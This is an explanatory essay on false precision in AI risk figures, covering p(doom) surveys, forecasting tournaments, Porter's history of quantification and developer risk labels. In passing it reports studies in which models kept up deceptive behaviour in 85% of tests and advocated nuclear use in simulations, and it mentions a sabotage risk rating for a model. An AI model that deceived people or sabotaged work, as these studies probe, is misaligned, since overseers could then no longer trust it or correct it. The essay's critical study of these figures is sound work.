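# False precision in AI risk assessment: how numbers hide judgment and how reviewers can find it

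## What false precision is and what an AI risk figure is made of

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. For example, a driver whose speedometer is accurate to about one mile per hour might read 60 miles per hour and report a speed of 96.56064 kilometres per hour. The conversion is correct, but the digits after the decimal point mean nothing. In AI risk assessment, which estimates what harm AI systems may do and how likely that harm is, false precision is harder to see because there is often no measurement behind the figure. Companies, governments and researchers publish percentages for human extinction, dollar figures for cybercrime and cost estimates for regulation, and many of these rest on somebody's judgment.

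Suppose two reports each contain a risk estimate of 5%. For one, an analyst checked the records of 8,000 companies and found that 400 had lost money to online fraud in the past year. For the other, an engineer thought for a while about whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years and settled on 5%. The two figures look the same, but anyone who repeats the analyst's count will get nearly the same result, while a colleague with the same reasons as the engineer might have written 1% or 20%.

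Readers tend to assume the engineer used a procedure when he didn't. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that this happens because most of the probabilities ordinary people see come from rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls. When an expert states a percentage, they therefore infer a well-understood method. Valentine's example is a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that the number was a guess. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

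### The basic terms

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of risk from risk science, a discipline that took shape in the 1980s around problems such as nuclear safety. Risk is "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, for something people value. Both uncertainty and severity matter, because a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 50% chance of losing $20,000 have the same average loss, $10,000, yet few people would call them the same risk.

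A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. For example, a fair die shows a six in about 1,000 of 6,000 throws. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given what that person knows. In an example from Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, someone expects a meeting to be a waste of time with 50% probability. That person has no record of past meetings to consult. Formally, degrees of belief only have to be consistent with one another. The engineer's 5% for catastrophe and 95% for "no catastrophe" are consistent because they add up to 100%, but 60% and 40% would be just as consistent.

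A single probability can also combine randomness and ignorance without distinguishing them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates them with the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling one. You also know that at least 1/6 of the sides have stars and that as many as 4/6 could. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and reporting only one hides the choice of question.

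A point estimate is a single number, such as "5%", and a range gives two ends, such as "2% to 15%". If the analyst picked her 8,000 companies at random from a much larger population, she can use standard statistics to estimate that the true rate is roughly 4.5% to 5.5%. The engineer has no formula for this and would have to judge the range too, but it would still help. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an evaluator tempted to write "40%" for the chance that a model produces false information might instead write "between 25% and 50%", meaning at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip.

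A point estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn takes a probability of 0.25 for AI-caused extinction by 2100, which one group of worried forecasters gave, and works backwards to the evidence that could produce it. If everything relevant to the question adds up to 1, one expert might hold evidence on all of it, with 0.25 pointing to catastrophe and 0.75 pointing away. Another might hold only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and know nothing about the remaining 0.996. Probability here is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence held, so the second expert's estimate is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003), which is also 0.25. A minister would want to know which expert gave the estimate.

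Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and precision is fineness of statement. If a cyberattack really cost $8.1 million, "about $8 million" is accurate, while "$5,237,410" is more precise and badly off. (Scientists also use "precision" for agreement between repeated measurements: a scale that shows 70.1, 70.2 and 70.1 kilograms for an 80-kilogram man is precise in that sense.)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 should occur. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and none happens, the forecaster may be perfectly calibrated, since that result would then have a 37% chance, or may have overstated every risk tenfold. Distinguishing the two would take several hundred comparable events, and no such record exists for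 extinction.

### Five places a risk figure can come from

The analyst's figure comes from a count, the most familiar source. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident this way, using the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that these estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for an insurer. The error to look for in a count is a poor match between the recorded cases and the one being estimated. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

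Counts also miss events. The statistician Philip Stark gives the example of counting birds killed by wind turbines. Searchers find fragments, two of which may come from one bird or two, and scavengers take some remains before searchers arrive. Counts of AI incidents likewise miss those nobody reported. Stark adds that a rate is not a probability. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will die next year, and one person in another group of 100 is named Philip. The rate is 1% in both groups, but only someone in the first is inclined to say "my chance is 1%", and that is correct only if something like a lottery determines who dies.

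Tests supply the second kind of figure. Lohn mentions one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and another in which they advocated tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. These are real frequencies, but only of what happened in the tests. How a real crisis would unfold, and how far leaders would defer to a model during it, remain unknown, and the nuclear simulations followed the two-bloc world of about 1958 to 1962. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts the weaknesses of current tests into three types. A test may measure test-taking quirks instead of ability (weak internal validity), its results may not carry over to real use (weak external validity), or it may fail to capture an abstract idea such as "deception" (weak construct validity). A simpler fault is to report results with no estimate of variability, which evaluators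 did 75% of the time in the fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed.

Expert guesses fill the gap where there is nothing to count or test. The best-known are p(doom) figures, which state how likely a person thinks it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that anybody who finds the question too tangled can just make up a number. Careful surveys do better, but their results reflect the leanings of whoever answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists, sought for their ability to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart, and acknowledges that such people have no forecasting record and may give poorly calibrated probabilities. Experts who volunteer for such surveys may also worry more than those who don't, and averaging more answers does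 not remove a leaning that most respondents share. The survey also used a single five-step severity scale for every risk, although a severe security breach is easier to picture than a severe but gradual social change.

A model output is the result of combining several inputs by a set of rules. This can work very well. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often a civilisation-ending one should occur, though nobody has recorded one. That model is based on physics. AI risk models have no comparable basis, so they are open to both parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the input values, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's structure is right.

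The inputs to a risk figure may themselves be guesses, and some now come from a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) instead of a person. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a language model play several experts in turn, collects one estimate from each, and takes the arithmetic mean. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares simulated experts with human ones and finds their probability estimates within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. But differences in the inputs carried through to the total risk, which the simulated experts may systematically understate. With the human estimates, risk also rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent could solve, while with the simulated ones it changed unevenly. The close agreement on probabilities shows that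 the language model resembles the human experts, but not that the human experts were right.

Analysts often run such a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and get a smooth spread of results. Stark objects that the spread contains only what the analyst put in. The simulation calculates the consequences of the assumed ranges, but it cannot show how likely anything is in the world.

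Some figures are thresholds that people chose, not estimates. Under a rule of thumb in American employment practice, hiring is unfair to a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If employers take 50% of applicants from the most-selected group, the threshold for other groups is 40%. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the 0.8 comes from legal precedent, and no evidence shows that it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. Such a threshold can be a sensible or foolish choice, but it is a mistake to read it as a finding and treat 39% and 41% as fundamentally different.

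An average reported without its spread also doesn't show how likely a result is to miss a threshold. Wilson and colleagues imagine a hiring tool whose ratio averages 0.85, above the threshold of 0.8. More variability around that average raises the probability of falling below 0.8 by more than 60%. If the average is 0.75, more variability makes a result below 0.8 less likely.

### Wrong, too exact, or empty

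People who object to a risk figure often confuse three complaints. One is that the figure is wrong. If 100 of the analyst's 400 companies turn out to have lost nothing, the rate is 3.75%, and her figure of 5% was wrong even though she had good reason to state it to the nearest percent.

False precision, strictly speaking, means giving a figure that is more exact than the evidence supports. Suppose the engineer revises his estimate to 5.3%. That may be close to the truth, but he has no evidence that distinguishes 5.3% from 4% or 8%. Rounding to 5% does not fully fix the problem, because a bare "5%" still suggests that he could rule out 1% and 20%.

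A figure can also be exact and mean almost nothing. A consultant scores a company's AI systems 4 for cyber risk, 2 for bias and 3 for privacy, and reports an overall risk of 3.0. The arithmetic is correct and anyone can repeat it, but the 3.0 doesn't measure any quantity. Better records would fix the analyst's error and an honest range would fix the engineer's, but neither would fix the consultant's average, because there is no true value for it to be close to.

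Quantification theater means producing numbers mainly to look rigorous, when they add little information to the judgment behind them. The consultant's 3.0 may be an example. Because the term depends on a number's purpose, it does not cover every case of false precision, such as a scientist forgetting to round. It can also apply to a modestly rounded number, if the number is only for show.

Stark calls a related fault "quantifauxcation". The podcast Nullius in Verba quotes his description of a number that is "in effect, made up, and then is given credence merely because it is quantitative". Neither making up the number nor believing it requires an intent to deceive. Stark thinks the habit is ingrained in how analysts handle uncertainty. When they combine a measured frequency with a personal degree of belief and call both "probability", they act as if thinking hard about an object were as good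 a way to find its weight as putting it on a scale.

This is a strong objection to treating the engineer's 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one if everyone understands the 5% as a belief. Stark allows that degrees of belief may serve a person who is betting their own money, but he asks why anyone else should trust that person's inner scale. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on recent doom percentages, argues that reading them like lottery odds creates an "illusion of precision", but does not object to the numbers as long as people take them as subjective confidence. That condition is hard to meet if Valentine is right about what readers infer.

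### Words hide judgment too

Dropping the number does not solve the problem very well. If the engineer writes that the risk of catastrophe is "significant", he has made the same judgment as before, but readers cannot tell whether he means 2% or 40%, and nobody will be able to show that he was wrong, whatever happens. *Sidebar #4*, a post on quantitative risk, finds the same fault in the risk matrix, a grid that turns likelihood and impact into a label such as "low" or "medium". A "low" risk may be one that would do negligible harm or one that would do terrible harm but is very unlikely, and the label does not distinguish them.

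In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities show how well people predict AI progress. This seems clearly right for events that happen often enough to check. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, for extinction, skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise.

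The decimal is only part of the problem, and replacing the number with an adjective would not solve it. The engineer would tell his readers more by writing "about 5%, which is my own guess, and I could not argue anyone out of 1% or 15%" than by giving a number or an adjective alone.

This account starts with the institutions that want risk figures. It then follows a figure from the guess through the calculation and the analyst's choices to its use by readers, in policy documents and in lobbying. Finally, it explains how reviewers can find the judgment in a figure and how analysts can report their uncertainty openly.

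## Why institutions under scrutiny turn to numbers

The engineer who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could have described the risk in words. Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professions adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them and they lack the power to resist. This is nearly the opposite of the view that numbers spread because they succeeded in physics and other fields adopt them as they mature.

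### Porter's argument

Porter (1996) observes in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that every science depends on skill, negotiation and trust. In a small group whose members know one another, nobody asks a colleague to spell these out. But when strangers take an interest, perhaps because public money is at stake or a rival wants the same job, they cannot tell an honest judgment from a favour to a friend, so they do not accept "in my experience" as a justification.

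How a profession responds to scrutiny depends on its power. Porter defines an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. Professions with that standing can decline to explain themselves further, but others have to offer something that outsiders can accept without trusting the person who produced it. Calculating by published rules meets this need because anyone who follows the rules should get the same answer, which is why Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

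He illustrates this with income tax. A state could ask people to contribute their fair share, but they would dwell on their hardships and pay little. It could appoint wise experts to tell each citizen what to pay. The experts might even do better than the tax code, but citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the state writes rules, and then more rules as accountants look for loopholes.

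Calculating gives people a limited kind of power. Legislators let economists near a decision on the assumption that they add nothing of their own, and critics can seriously damage an economist by showing that he was creative with the figures. But calculation still involves judgment, and Porter writes of the "surreptitious acts of judgment" that accountants make while they appear to be doing routine sums. This part of his argument matters most for false precision, because it explains why whoever produces a figure has a professional reason to hide how much of it is opinion.

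British actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, kept their professional discretion under government pressure, but American accountants had less success. In the nineteenth century, after some British insurance companies collected premiums and then failed, a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could recognise a sound company. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), the experienced actuaries replied that no objective procedure could identify one and that state rules might only yield "uniform errors". They also argued, as Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* recounts, that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily. Leading American accountants made a similar case for professional judgment in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission,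 which regulates the stock market, from dictating everything to it. One accountant, Walter Wilcox, complained in 1941 that cost figures "give a false impression of accuracy".

These cases are few, and Britain and America differ in much besides the standing of their accountants. Porter's better evidence comes from comparisons that hold more constant. Doctors kept using their own judgment to diagnose patients, but regulators were powerful enough to require statistical tests of new drugs. Psychologists took up formal statistical tests before physicists did, though physics should have led if fields adopted numbers simply because they matured. Parapsychologists, who study telepathy and the like, were also early users of these tests, and they badly needed to show that they were objective.

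### The Army engineers and the French engineers

Porter's longest American example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, according to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, other officials usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. In 1936 Congress passed a flood control act that required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. The Congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom checked the arithmetic closely.

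But Depression-era spending had made water projects large enough to attract opposition. Electric utilities regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads did not want to compete with government canals. Both sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, its freight forecasts and its interest rates.

The choice of interest rate can decide such a case. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. If the engineers discount future benefits at 3% a year, those benefits are worth about $12.9 million today, and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29. At 5% they are worth about $9.1 million, the ratio is 0.91, and the costs exceed the benefits. An engineer who had once picked 3% because it seemed reasonable now needed a rule to justify the choice.

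The utilities and railroads won few of these battles, but they made the Corps's discretion very hard to defend. Rival agencies weakened it more. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive made the award depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the larger benefits. Each agency used its own method and got the answer that suited it. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials wrote uniform methods and hired academic economists to apply them. Cost-benefit analysis had started as a working practice among engineers, and economists gave it a theory only after the fighting had begun.

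French state engineers also had to decide which railways and bridges were worth building, and they faced similar demands to replace expert judgment with rules that anyone could apply. They had the mathematics to do so. Jules Dupuit, one of these engineers, published a method for measuring the benefits of public works in 1844, more than ninety years before the American flood act. Yet the engineers kept their discretion. According to Hagendijk's review essay on Porter's book, Porter's explanation is that they were a professional elite with a firm place inside a centralised state. They also had a common training, and the founding of the École Polytechnique in 1794 gave them a collective identity that earlier engineers had lacked, according to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*.

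Surfing Complexity instead groups the French case with the American one, as a place where political pressure was too strong for governments to defer to engineers. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as giving in to political pressure. An engineer can calculate a great deal and still be free to overrule the result, and the Corps lost that freedom. Porter's thesis is therefore more about binding rules of calculation than about whether experts will use numbers at all.

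### Scientists who distrusted themselves

Porter's officials gave up judgment because other people distrusted them, but scientists have also given it up because they distrusted themselves. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace this through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what their objects look like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or composed a "typical" specimen and were proud of the experience that let them do it. In the second half of the nineteenth century, their successors began to distrust such choices and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, because a machine does not tire and has no theory to protect. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. Its practitioners followed a fixed procedure so that their judgment would seem to play no part.

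Keeping the observer out of a result and getting the result right are separate aims, and a scientist who pursues one can lose some of the other. In a review of a later book by the same historians, American Scientist (2008) gives the example of snowflakes, which eighteenth-century artists drew as perfectly symmetrical, while photographs show that no single snowflake is. The photograph is truer to one snowflake, but the drawing may be better for learning to recognise the type. By the twentieth century many scientists had accepted that observers need trained judgment, and they still prefer hand drawing for tasks such as mapping the Moon's surface.

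The British statistician Karl Pearson connects this history with Porter's. In *The Grammar of Science* (1892) he held that a scientist must strive for "self-elimination in his judgments", and American social scientists, who had little personal authority, found the message useful. They taught statistics as one mechanical method, although statisticians disagreed about which method was right. Pearson himself did not think calculation was automatic. In an interview in *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss his wish for a statistical elite with the education to know which calculation a situation called for.

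### The benzene decision

An agency can also turn to numbers because a court may strike down its rules. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the lower limit would prevent. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*.

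No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, read the law as requiring OSHA to show that the existing level posed a "significant" risk and that the new limit would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand, he thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

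Stevens denied that he was putting OSHA in a "mathematical straitjacket". He said it could make cautious assumptions and did not need anything close to scientific certainty. The dissenters, led by Justice Thurgood Marshall, replied that the ruling left workers to bear the medical uncertainty, since OSHA had acted precisely because nobody could yet measure the risk well.

The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study had already estimated small chances of disaster at nuclear power plants, and OSHA now had a strong reason to use the same technique. When it reissued the 1 part per million limit in 1987, it included numerical estimates of leukaemia deaths. It also came to treat one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as a benchmark for "significant", although Stevens had offered that figure only as an illustration. This case fits Porter's account unusually well, because the agency, the chemical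 and the proposed limit stayed the same while the legal exposure changed.

### AI developers, auditors and institutes

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly describe risk in words. A simple version of Porter's thesis would predict that they publish calculated risks, because they have plenty of critics. In August 2024 OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and "medium" for persuasion. In October 2025 Anthropic judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low", though not negligible.

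Europe's main guidance for such companies, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), lets them keep doing this. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates. A developer may give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. OSHA had to show a court that a risk was significant, whereas a developer that signs the Code can call a risk "moderate" and still be using an accepted format.

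Ziosi and colleagues also find that the leading developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as enough to give a novice real help with a weapon, at which the company promises extra safeguards. (Some laws instead use the amount of computation used to train a model.) A developer can run many tests against a capability threshold without estimating how likely harm is.

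Numbers are more common in outside audits, but distrust may not be the reason. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Other researchers they cite argue that these conditions favour fast quantitative methods over slower study of how people use a system. The number is quick to produce and the developer controls it. Porter's Corps was in nearly the opposite position, because it faced hostile questioning. Government safety institutes, which test models on behalf of states, also publish success rates. Porter would expect this of public bodies with little legal power, but tests naturally produce success rates, so the institutes would publish them even if he were wrong.

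A proposal by two independent researchers is much closer to his pattern. Murphy and Matthews (2026) wrote the conference paper *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* in response to a 2025 US executive order and the government's AI Action Plan, which call for AI systems "free from ideological bias". They argue that company risk assessments rely too heavily on subjective scores, and they offer 64 observable factors instead. Where an assessor would have guessed how likely a biased decision is, she now records whether the company has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is, whether the use is new and how often such incidents have happened before.

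The passages that Murphy and Matthews quote concern the AI systems that the government buys, not how a company should assess risk. Murphy and Matthews themselves extended the demand for objectivity to company risk assessment. Their scheme should help two assessors agree on whether a bias test took place, and it should make a missing test easier to notice. But somebody still had to choose the 64 factors and decide how they add up. If a completed bias test lowers the score by one point when it should lower it by three, every assessor will make the same mistake, which is what the Victorian actuaries meant by uniform errors.

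The evidence on AI therefore suggests that exposure to criticism is not enough to make institutions turn to numbers. It is still consistent with a narrower claim, that institutions adopt binding calculation when an opponent can force them to show their workings or can overturn the decision. Railroads could question the Corps in Congress, and oil companies could take OSHA to court. The auditors in those early studies, by contrast, depended on the developer for access and pay. In this respect AI developers resemble the British actuaries, who asked the public to rely on their judgment and got their way.

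The thesis becomes circular if we call every institution that uses words strong and every one that calculates weak. To avoid this, we have to establish first who can demand an explanation from the institution and who can reverse its decisions. The thesis then implies that if a regulator or court gains the power to reject a developer's "low" risk rating for lack of support, numerical estimates should follow within a few years, whether or not the evidence has improved.

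Developers may have other reasons for using words. They lack past cases to count, and some harms, such as violations of human rights, are hard to quantify. Lawyers may also prefer "very low" to a published one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths, because a plaintiff could later quote the number. These reasons are compatible with Porter's, and the public record does not show how much each one matters.

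### What written rules are good for

Critics of quantification say that it lets officials escape responsibility by leaving decisions to the numbers (*Quantification*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). Porter shares some of this worry but does not want to go back to unexplained discretion, because rules at least treat everyone the same. In the interview with Florin, he imagines a welfare office where a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may favour those whose suffering is close to them, and applicants who seem different will do badly even if nobody means them harm.

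Companies have a similar problem. Murphy and Matthews point out that a team building an AI system has reasons to call its risks manageable, since a high risk rating can delay the launch or require more spending on controls. Requiring a record of whether a test took place makes it harder to call the risks manageable, even if the final score means little.

Outsiders can also check the parts of a calculation, which they cannot do with a bare verdict. The utilities argued that the Corps's engineers had ignored how demand varies over the day when they calculated the benefits of electricity from dams. If a developer writes only that the risk of a major cyberattack is "low", a critic can disagree but cannot point to the omitted factor. Informal regulation can fail badly when outsiders cannot check it. Issues in Science and Technology links Britain's "mad cow" epidemic to the complacency of a closed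 system in which the government did not even build a database of affected herds.

Opponents can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and well-funded opponents can check more of them. On the Kings River, both agencies showed their calculations, but this did not settle anything. Porter suggests letting professional discretion temper the rules, which would work only if professionals admit when they use it. Environmental risk assessors had gone some way towards this by 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology. They argued openly about their numbers, nobody doubted that values and assumptions affected the results, and admitting this made the field stronger.

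## How expert guesses become percentages

There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so an institution that wants a number for that risk has to ask people for one. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts. The organizers choose the experts, word the question and decide what form the answers take. The experts may discuss the question. The organizers then combine the answers into one published figure. Any of these steps can change that figure.

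Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such figures, but they think the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate and best-run exercise of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or threats to humanity in general. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

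Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological risk, the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups to debate. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. After a second debate, everyone forecast again. The groups debated 59 questions.

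Ordinary forecasting contests reward people whose predictions come true, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had acknowledged a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that feedback in this field comes too slowly for the usual format. The organisers therefore also paid participants for giving persuasive reasons and used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

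The median superforecaster (the middle one when the answers are ranked) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists the forecasts as yearly risks. Converted to total risk over the 78 years to 2100, the full range of nonzero answers runs from 1 in 100 billion to 92%. Without the most extreme 5% at each end, the range is still about one in a million to 37%.

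### Who answers

The two groups answered the same question at the same time, but their medians differ by a factor of eight, so the result depended heavily on who was asked.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had also attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many worry about human extinction. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). One commenter suspects, though nobody has tested it, that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might have made them more willing to believe in an AI catastrophe.

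A survey from February 2026 selected its respondents much more strongly. It went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and in the wider effort to prevent human extinction. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is very small rarely make a career of reducing it, so the result is weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe.

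The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated memos promoting some of those ideas. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which may well be right but doesn't address the complaint about the invitations.

A broader group of specialists isn't a neutral panel either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Whether people want a panel that has studied the arguments or see it as biased will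 depend on how good they think the arguments are.

### What the question says

The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, and it included permanent disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. It would therefore be wrong to report the result as "Safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI kills everyone," even though the number is correct.

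The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about two kinds of harm, either of which a headline could call a "major AI disaster". The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For an AI catastrophe that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive, all but one of the experts' medians were in single figures.

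The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who agreed with both estimates and thought the two cases equally likely would answer 6% if the question didn't mention the speed of progress. If the same person thought rapid progress had only a one-in-five chance, they would answer 3.6%. A single p(doom) therefore depends on a forecast of technical progress that the reader can't see.

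The gap between forecasters also depends on the date they are asked about. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%).

Most questions also don't specify what governments will do in the meantime. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but we would still need people to work on deflection. A minister needs to know the risk if she acts and the risk if she doesn't, but a respondent's single probability for AI already includes a guess about what she will do.

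### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their answers depended greatly on the answer format. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. The median estimate for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

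titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains this as anchoring, the pull that a number already seen exerts on later estimates. Lightning makes people think of tiny chances. Percentages may pull the other way, because the percentages we meet in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. But the follow-up changed two things at once, the examples and the format, so it can't show which of them mattered. A commenter on the tournament proposed a way to find out. One group would answer in percentages after seeing tiny ones, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and another would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as 1 in 6 for a die.

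It is not known whether experts would shift as much. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A critic answered that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the superforecasters' estimate fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

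Katja Grace, who leads regular surveys of AI researchers, gives a different defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median researcher in her surveys puts the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who hadn't.

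The first of these arguments assumes that respondents have a tiny number in mind before they see the question. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. He never had a tiny number in mind, though the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Grace's second argument is stronger because people who have thought about AI for years have had time to get past Ed's mistake, though they are also self-selected.

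### What discussion changed

Four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, though each had something to offer the other. The experts knew things about the technology that the superforecasters didn't, and the superforecasters might notice that the experts' reasoning would have predicted many disasters that never came. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little risk that events would embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other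 participants were.

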